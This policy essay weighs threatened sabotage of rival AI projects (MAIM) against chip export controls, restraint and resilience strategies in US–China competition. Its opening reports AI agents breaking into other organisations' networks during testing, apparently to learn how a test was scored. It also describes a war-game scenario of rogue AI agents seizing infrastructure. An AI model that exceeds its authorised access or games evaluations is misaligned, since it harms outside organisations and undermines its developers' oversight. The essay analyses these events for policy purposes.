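An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task by itself, which can include using other computers. In 2026, several agents broke into systems that their developers had not meant them to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their software had entered other organisations' networks during internal testing (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*).

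Confusion about an attack can last for days or months. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how a test's scoring worked, a motive that Hugging Face would have found very difficult to guess. Anthropic took longer, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

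Both companies admitted what had happened, and their victims were not foreign governments. If the agents had entered a Chinese AI laboratory while Washington was threatening to sabotage Chinese AI projects, Washington would have been Beijing's obvious suspect for at least a week. The American government could have honestly denied responsibility without knowing that an American company had done it.

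RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that explored a more extreme version. People playing senior American officials met as the National Security Council's principals committee and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The AI took control of robots, drones, and systems that run water and power supplies. Knowing who was responsible was one of the main things the players needed before they could shape an international response. An exercise can't show how often real officials would blame the wrong party, but this one suggests they would want to know who was responsible before deciding whom to confront.

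AI can also mislead a government about what its rival is doing. In the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that during the war with Iran that spring, American forces received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo list, and the chatbot had reached this wrong conclusion by combining public information with secret intercepts.

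The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, so the officials who received it treated it like any other. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Officials took a closer look shortly before the operation and discovered the mistake.

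Ynet, Engadget and Hindustan Times agree on these facts, but they all rely on CNN, so they do not independently confirm the story. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, blamed an "automated military surveillance platform", which differs noticeably from CNN's account. If a newspaper can garble such an incident within weeks, a government trying to understand one within hours might also get it wrong.

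One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but boarding the ship might well not have led to one. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious but did not fight. In 2026, however, American forces were already at war nearby and apparently came close to acting before anyone checked the evidence.

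Mueller thinks that wars don't start by accident, and says the historical evidence for this is strong. The case of the Chinese ship is consistent with his view, because boarding it would have been a deliberate decision. But a government can deliberately attack a harmless target because its information is wrong. An AI-written report that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion could do more harm than one about a ship's cargo, because the government couldn't check it by boarding a ship and inspecting the cargo.

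### The US–China channel

Hotlines might prevent some of these mistakes. Before a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, The Standard called for one to deal with false alarms caused by AI. On 25 September 2026, after the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

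An agreement to talk, like this one, can fail when it is needed most. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if somebody answers, the caller has to know what happened. An AI channel would have been of limited use in the first week after the attack on Hugging Face, when nobody in Washington could have explained the attack. The channel would work better if AI companies had to report such incidents to their governments within hours, and if each government had agreed beforehand what technical evidence to share.

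The channel may also be hard to combine with threats of sabotage. A government that has threatened to sabotage dangerous projects will have trouble persuading its rival that a particular failure was an accident. Covert sabotage would make this worse, because the saboteur would have to lie over the channel or stay silent, and the rival would be less likely to believe its next denial.

### The legal position

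The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a particular use of force would be illegal, threatening it would be illegal too. A state that openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centers could therefore break international law before attacking.

There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but it is very unlikely to authorise an attack on the United States, China or Russia, because each has a veto. States may also defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", which many lawyers think includes an attack that is about to happen. The traditional standard for such cases comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need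 for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no time for deliberation.

Sabotaging an AI project because of what it might become would rarely meet that standard. Mueller likewise notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

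MAIM's supporters could appeal to a looser reading of self-defence, which some American and British officials have favoured. Under this reading, a state may use force if it has reached its last chance to prevent a grave attack, even if the attack isn't minutes away. Stopping a recursion that would soon make a rival unstoppable might look like a last chance. But the state would still have to show that the rival was going to attack, and building a powerful technology is not normally an attack.

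The law on hacking is less settled. Most governments accept that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace, and a common test compares the effects of a cyberattack with those of a conventional attack. Hacking that made a generator explode could count as force, while spoiling a training run probably would not. That might still violate the victim's sovereignty, but the victim would have a much weaker case for responding with missiles.

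Once fighting has begun, the laws of war protect civilian buildings. An attacker may target something only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians also must not be excessive compared with that advantage. China has ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, and the United States accepts most of the basic principles without having ratified it.

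A data center used to plan military operations could be a lawful target in a war, but attacking one that only runs chatbots would be much harder to justify. The difficult case is a commercial laboratory building an AI that its government might later use as a weapon. The laws of war take account of a building's intended future use, but an attacker needs more than a guess about it. If a state carried out MAIM's most extreme threats and bombed a rival's facility, the victim would probably have the better legal case and could claim self-defence if it struck back.

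### Would an agreed ladder make war less likely?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself and expect a ladder to reduce them. There is some support for the first claim. When RAND extended its model of the race between the US and China to include AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and possible pre-emptive strikes, each addition made the competition less stable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see serious danger in an all-out race, which they think comes from the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

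Experts disagree about why racing is dangerous, and this affects whether sabotage would help. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that racing is dangerous because speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Slowing everyone down should then reduce the risk. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the worst danger lies in a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else can do. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. If she is right, repeated sabotage could prolong that period and would encourage everyone to hide their work.

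An escalation ladder would probably be most useful after a limited attack, which the victim might otherwise mistake for the start of a war. The two countries could also agree not to attack certain targets, such as nuclear command systems and hospitals. Brundage favours graded responses, each with clear triggers. He distinguishes enforcing agreed safety standards from a pre-emptive strike, which he thinks is more likely when no such standards exist.

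But his distinction works only if the rival has accepted the standards. If Washington published a ladder by itself, Beijing would know what to expect but wouldn't see it as any more legitimate. The Cold War precedent is discouraging. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, but the Soviet Union never agreed to follow the steps in order and publicly rejected the idea that a nuclear war could stay limited.

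Threatening sabotage could also make accidents more dangerous. Suppose a country's large data centers suffer 50 serious accidental failures a year and its rival secretly causes one more. If investigators can't tell sabotage from accidents, any given failure has about a 2 per cent chance of being sabotage (1 in 51). If the rival adopts MAIM and causes 10 failures instead, the chance rises to about 17 per cent (10 in 60). Most failures would still be accidents, but the government would have much better reason to suspect an attack. An escalation ladder wouldn't help it tell the difference, and might lead it to expect a worse attack next.

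An escalation ladder helps least when a weaker country thinks it is running out of time to act. That country understands its rival's actions but fears what the rival will be able to do in a few years. An agreed list of responses doesn't make the rival's promises about those years more believable. If the ladder also reserves missile strikes for the last stage of a project, the weaker country may conclude that waiting would leave it with only the most dangerous option.

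## How does threatened sabotage compare with chip controls, restraint and resilience?

Chip controls are the safer tool while they work. A government can tighten, loosen or lift them without attacking anyone, but they lose most of their force once the rival makes enough chips of its own. Sabotage would still be possible then, but it would replace only part of the lost leverage, and a rival that makes its own chips would recover faster than one that imports them. Some analysts at RAND would rather depend on neither tool. They want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's progress in AI, so that it has less need to stop that progress.

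### Chip controls and sabotage side by side

| | Chip-based enforcement | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What its user must know | Who gets chips and where they end up | Which project is dangerous, how far along it is and how to disable it |
| How finely its user can adjust it | Finely, by changing the number of chips, their quality or the terms of sale | Roughly, since an attacker can choose a target but can't be sure of the damage |
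| Whether its user can undo it | Mostly, by resuming sales | Sometimes after a cyberattack, never after a missile strike |
| How fast it acts | Overnight for rented compute, over months or years for everything else | Within hours once the attacker has a way in, which may take years to find |
| Who can use it | The United States and a few allied suppliers | Any state with good hackers or long-range weapons, including the rival |
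| What it costs its user | Lost sales and retaliation in trade | Lost access for its spies, and retaliation in kind or worse |
| Risk of war | Low | Low for covert sabotage, high for missile strikes |
| What happens as the rival becomes self-sufficient | It stops working, with chipmaking tools the last thing to lose their value | It stays possible, but the rival repairs the damage faster |

A chip supplier can restrict sales without knowing much about its customer's plans, because having fewer chips limits both ordinary chatbots and an intelligence recursion. Officials do have to catch smugglers, and they probably don't catch very many, given how widely Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips that reached China illegally vary. But a mistake by an official lets some chips through or leaves an innocent customer without them, while a mistake by a saboteur wrecks a harmless data center in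 another country.

A chip export ban requires little information, but it takes effect slowly and affects every chip user in the country. A country with 1,000,000 chips that was buying another 25,000 a month would still have all 1,000,000 the day after a ban. A year later it would have 300,000 fewer chips than it had planned, and its hospitals and universities would have lost out along with whatever project had worried the supplier.

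Sabotage can make a rival's AI project harder to monitor. Hackers who can disable a data center can often also watch what goes on inside it, but they may lose that access as soon as they use it to break something. A government that sabotages a project might therefore know less about it when deciding whether to attack again.

### A threat that both sides can make

Withholding chips is a refusal to trade, so the supplier does nothing on the rival's territory, and the ban works without the rival having to believe a threat. The supplier can end the dispute by resuming sales, though the rival never gets back the months it lost. Sabotage requires someone to carry it out or convince the rival that they will, and the earlier calculations suggest this is hard for anything big enough to matter.

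Between the United States and China, only the United States can also use AI chip exports as leverage. China can restrict minerals, but it can't cut American companies off from Nvidia. Both countries can threaten sabotage, and the United States has far more to lose. Suppose the United States has 16 units of training compute and China has 1, the ratio IFP estimates. If each destroyed half of the other's compute, the ratio would stay the same, but the United States would lose 8 units and China would lose half a unit. China wouldn't catch up in chips, though it might welcome a slowdown in both countries.

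Moving from chip controls to MAIM would also change Washington's goal. Chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, while MAIM is meant to stop anyone, including the United States, from using a lead to dominate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM could mean locking in today's balance of power and giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They also expect domestic opponents to portray any deal with China based on MAIM as giving in to blackmail.

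Beijing might see the same change as an improvement. Export controls impose limits on China that don't apply to the United States, whereas MAIM would at least restrain both countries. China could conceivably prefer mutual threats to American export licences, even though the threats are more dangerous.

### Substitutes or complements?

Chip controls and sabotage are both complements and substitutes, because having one makes the other more effective but also less necessary.

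A simple sum shows how they reinforce each other. Suppose a rival has 400,000 chips, needs 1,000,000 for a dangerous project and gets 50,000 new ones a month. The time it needs is:

months = (chips needed − chips held + chips destroyed) ÷ new chips per month

Without interference, acquiring 600,000 chips at 50,000 a month takes 12 months. An embargo cuts the supply to 20,000 a month, and an attack destroys 200,000 chips.

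| | No attack | With the attack | Delay the attack adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| Embargo | 30 months | 40 months | 10 months |

The attack adds two and a half times as much delay when an embargo is in force. If the rival becomes self-sufficient and still makes 50,000 chips a month, the embargo has no effect and the attack again adds 4 months, or only 2 if the rival makes 100,000 a month. This calculation ignores the time needed to rebuild the site, which would lengthen some of these delays.

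The same table shows why they are also substitutes. A government that wanted to delay the project by a year could do it with the embargo alone, which adds 18 months, and would have no reason to risk an attack. Once the embargo stops working, the government has more reason to consider sabotage, but by then sabotage is also less effective.

Abecassis of MIRI asks why states haven't already gone beyond export controls and threatened or used sabotage to stop AI progress. One answer is that the United States hasn't needed to, because it could withhold chips. But China has never been able to withhold AI chips from the United States, and there is no public sign that it has threatened sabotage. That is a little evidence that a lack of export leverage isn't enough to make a government threaten sabotage. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't find American AI frightening enough yet, or are preparing quietly.

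Chip controls and threatened sabotage can also interfere with each other. A seller who requires location checks learns where the chips are, which is useful both for enforcing a licence and for planning an attack. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips had a "backdoor", which the company denied. If Washington openly threatened to disable Chinese data centers, Beijing would have a much better reason to refuse American chips that could report their position, and Washington could lose its remaining export leverage.

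### Could sabotage do the jobs that chips did?

Export leverage let the United States slow China down, reward it for meeting conditions, and punish violations in proportion. Washington has used it far more to slow China down than to reward or punish it.

Sabotage can slow a particular project, but it's a poor way to slow a whole industry. In the example above, the rival gets 600,000 new chips a year. To match a ban that cut this by a third, an attacker would have to destroy about 200,000 chips every year, roughly the number in a 300-megawatt site. Nobody has kept up a campaign like that against a nuclear power, and it would look very much like a war. A trade official can maintain a ban indefinitely by refusing licences.

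Sabotage is worse still as a source of rewards. A country that buys chips gains something new, while one that complies with a threat only keeps what it already had, and only if the other side keeps its word. Abecassis sees promise in combining threats with inducements, such as a share in the benefits of AI. Inducements would provide the reward that sabotage lacks, but it isn't obvious what a country with its own chips and good models would want. Access to better chipmaking tools is one possibility, since China will probably need those for longest. Selling them would help China make more chips, so Washington would get good behaviour now but lose some of its leverage later.

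In theory, either chip controls or sabotage could punish a breach in proportion. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 chips, which give it 12 million chip-months of computing a year, and its rival decides that a minor violation deserves a loss of 5 per cent, or 600,000 chip-months. A supplier could hold back 50,000 chips for a year. A hacker could cause the same loss by shutting down a site with 400,000 chips for a month and a half.

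The supplier can be fairly confident of its figure, but the hacker can't control how long repairs take. If they took six months, the punishment would be four times what the hacker intended, and the victim might reasonably conclude that all of it was deliberate. Amazon's damaged data centers in the Gulf have been out of service for longer than six months. The punishment is also likely to fall short, because a good operator might have the site running again in two days and learn that the threat was nothing to worry about.

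Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that sabotage is enough by itself. They expect the threat to lead to enforceable agreements, which would include rewards for the rival. Negotiators would still need something to offer, and chips are the obvious candidate only while the rival wants them.

### Do chip controls hasten their own end?

Critics say chip controls provoke China and push it to make its own chips sooner. China's purchasing rules and older semiconductor programmes provide mixed evidence that the controls caused this push. Even if controls do speed up China's chipmaking, they may still be worth using.

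Suppose strict controls would slow China's AI progress by 30 per cent until China became self-sufficient in chips after 6 years, while loose controls would slow it by 10 per cent for 10 years. The strict controls would set China back 1.8 years in total (6 × 0.3) and the loose ones 1 year (10 × 0.1). The loose controls would have to last 18 years to match the strict ones.

The objection that strict chip controls hasten self-sufficiency becomes much stronger if the timing of leverage matters more than the total amount. If the most dangerous projects came between the seventh and tenth years, a government that had chosen strict controls would have no chips left to withhold, while one that had chosen looser controls could still bargain. Hastening self-sufficiency should therefore be a serious worry for someone who expects superintelligence in ten years, but a fairly minor one for someone who expects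 it within five.

None of this is a reason to prefer sabotage. China has answered chip controls with limits on mineral exports and threats of further countermeasures, which are costly but far short of war. A threat to its data centers would surely provoke it more, and would also encourage it to make more chips at home, because a country that can replace its losses has less to fear. If chip controls are too provocative, milder policies make more sense than sabotage, and RAND researchers have proposed two.

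### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear planning, a country rides out an attack if enough of its forces survive for it to respond. An enemy that knows this has little to gain from attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller draw on this kind of Cold War thinking in the strategy they call AGI Rideout. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards. The strategy isn't a plan to win the race or slow it.

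They propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack wouldn't disrupt its progress and rivals would have less reason to try one. They also propose getting better at countering new weapons that a rival develops with AI, since those could tempt it into aggression. If both efforts worked, a rival that reached AGI first wouldn't have the United States at its mercy.

An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), says the strategy includes a new agency for responding to AI threats and an intelligence center to watch foreign AI. That description is second-hand, but the review reasonably argues that if governments can't reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI, they may also struggle to spot its new weapons early enough to counter them. Weapons are probably easier to detect because somebody has to build and test them, though that doesn't help much with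 cyberweapons.

Rideout is attractive once export leverage is gone because it doesn't require any power over the rival. It would work just as well against a China that made all its own chips, and it doesn't require the rival to believe a threat or let inspectors in.

It does require that being first isn't decisive. Frelinger and Mueller blame much of the danger on the belief that it is, and a RAND exercise gives them some support. Players recommended an American response to the development of an AGI, and those who thought the AGI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Real officials would plausibly react the same way, though the players were not a country's actual leaders.

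In the RAND report *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) goes further and argues that a country that copes well with AI accidents could overtake one that got the best AI first. Complex technologies routinely produce accidents, and he thinks countries should care about their net benefits from AI, meaning the gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. He focuses more on how people use AI than on how developers build it, and draws lessons from civil defence and from American preparations for terrorism after 2001.

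A made-up example shows how small differences in growth could add up. Suppose the winner of the race starts with an economy 10 per cent larger than its rival's, but accidents hold its growth to 7 per cent a year while the better-prepared rival grows at 8 per cent. The rival catches up after about ten years. That supports Jackson's point, but his argument depends heavily on the winner leaving its rival alone during those years.

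RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would reinforce itself. MAIM's supporters fear that automated research would produce a lead that keeps growing. They would presumably reply to Frelinger and Mueller that no country could develop countermeasures fast enough.

Most estimates put China about six months behind the United States in AI. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country six months behind would be missing as much progress as the world now makes in five years. Its rival would still have to manufacture and test any new weapons it designed, so a country with missile submarines at sea could probably survive those six months. Surviving a lag of several years would be much harder, and so would surviving a rival that used its lead to prevent anyone else from catching up.

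Rideout also does little to protect against a rival losing control of its AI. Better defences against hackers and engineered diseases would help against an escaped AI of moderate ability, but they might be useless against a superintelligence. If so, the only protection is to make sure that nobody builds one.

### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps over a long period, with AI becoming superhuman in some fields years before others. Biology and strategic decisions, for instance, may be too complicated for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly. Scientists will still have to validate its discoveries, and factories will have to make its products. If he is right, no country would suddenly be able to impose its will on the rest.

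On this view, the likelier danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a model causing serious damage without instructions. Bombing a rival's data centers would do nothing about most of them. Mazarr suggests a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which he describes as a tentative idea. It has four elements:

1. Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and work together on dangers that both fear. The United States also avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate anyone.
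2. Intelligence. The United States learns as much as it can about AI projects in China and elsewhere, and watches for early signs of misuse or loss of control.
3. Investment. The United States keeps developing and using AI so that it never falls far enough behind to feel desperate.
4. Resilience. It protects, disperses and duplicates its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society for disruption through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training.

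Mazarr's alternative to MAIM centres on resilience. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither superpower being able to strike first without facing retaliation. He proposes keeping enough means of retaliation that no country could expect to gain from an attack made possible by superintelligence.

The promises are the weakest element, as Mazarr more or less accepts. He says the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats them as a foundation for other measures. RAND's game-theory model gives some reason for optimism. Its simplest version predicts mutual sabotage, but adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation against AI-designed pathogens would be a sensible place to start, because neither government gains if terrorists get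 them.

Some of the elements conflict with each other. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions but to hide parts of its AI infrastructure, and to learn everything it can about Chinese AI while making its own harder to see. If China did the same, each country would be trying to see into the other's laboratories while hiding its own. He would probably say that the aim is to hide targets, not intentions, but an analyst in Beijing who can't find an American data center can't know why it is hidden.

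Supporters of MAIM disagree with Mazarr mainly about speed. If fully automated research produced a sudden jump in capabilities, his promises would be harder to keep just when they mattered, and a country that had given up sabotage would have no quick way to respond. Mazarr admits that things could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary limits without a way to detect and stop violations. This objection applies more to a voluntary halt than to Mazarr's proposal, which doesn't ask anyone to halt. But his strategy would therefore leave both countries free to build superintelligence, which won't satisfy anyone worried about losing control of it.

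Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller made the related criticism that MAIM rewards whoever reaches superintelligence fastest, because a state that got there before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. This gives a country that fears sabotage a reason to hurry. Mazarr doubts that anyone will get such a sudden advantage, but the criticism holds on MAIM's own assumptions.

### Hardening and threatening to retaliate

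A country could also refuse to accept MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might do this. It would protect its AI projects against attack, commit in advance to massive retaliation if anyone still attacked them, and make it hard for outsiders to judge how advanced the projects were or where to strike. This combines deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, but uses both to deter the saboteur.

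Of all the options, this one best suits a country that believes being first is decisive and expects to be first. Wildeford and Delaney say it "retains the option of decisive US victory". They call it risky, but they don't think it's obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder. A country that is behind still gains something from protecting its projects, but it has less reason to risk a war over them.

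A defender of MAIM who replied to their article calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening". He considers it plausible but destabilising, and says governments might regard such a policy as an act of war once they took AI seriously enough. He also thinks a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data center while its rival was still building it. Hendrycks and Khoja's objections that hardening diverts money from research and looks hostile apply here too.

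MAIM's supporters are right that protection is costly, but the cost may not deter anyone. Suppose a project would take 12 months without protection and has a 50 per cent chance of suffering an attack that delays it by another 12. Its expected length is 18 months. If protection took a fifth of the budget and slowed the work in proportion, the project would take 15 months (12 ÷ 0.8). If protection also cut the chance of a successful attack to 10 per cent, the expected length would be 15 + 0.1 × 12 = 16.2 months, so a developer in a hurry would pay for it. Protection becomes more worthwhile as the threat of sabotage becomes more believable, so the threats MAIM's supporters recommend give states a reason to protect projects that those supporters want left vulnerable.

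Threats of massive retaliation can also be hard to believe. Few people would expect an American president to start a major war because a training run had gone wrong, particularly if nobody could prove that China was responsible. The threat is more convincing as a response to missiles. Under a policy of hardening and retaliation, the threat might therefore work well against the most violent attacks but poorly against covert sabotage, so hardening would have to protect against it. A promise to retaliate automatically would also be dangerous after an accident, because the government would be under pressure to act before it knew what had happened.

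Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this policy from Rideout or Mazarr's strategy. All three involve better protected and more widely dispersed data centers, whether the country wants to survive a rival's success or guarantee its own. Mazarr's promises of restraint are partly meant to address this ambiguity, but a country seeking dominance could make the same promises.

What the country protects might be a better guide. Stronger power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems help it survive no matter who gets superintelligence first, and they do very little to speed up a secret project. MAIM requires only that destabilising AI projects stay vulnerable, so its supporters have no reason to object to these protections. A buried training site is much harder to explain as a precaution. A government that wanted resilience without alarming its rivals could protect everything else first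 and leave its largest training sites above ground.
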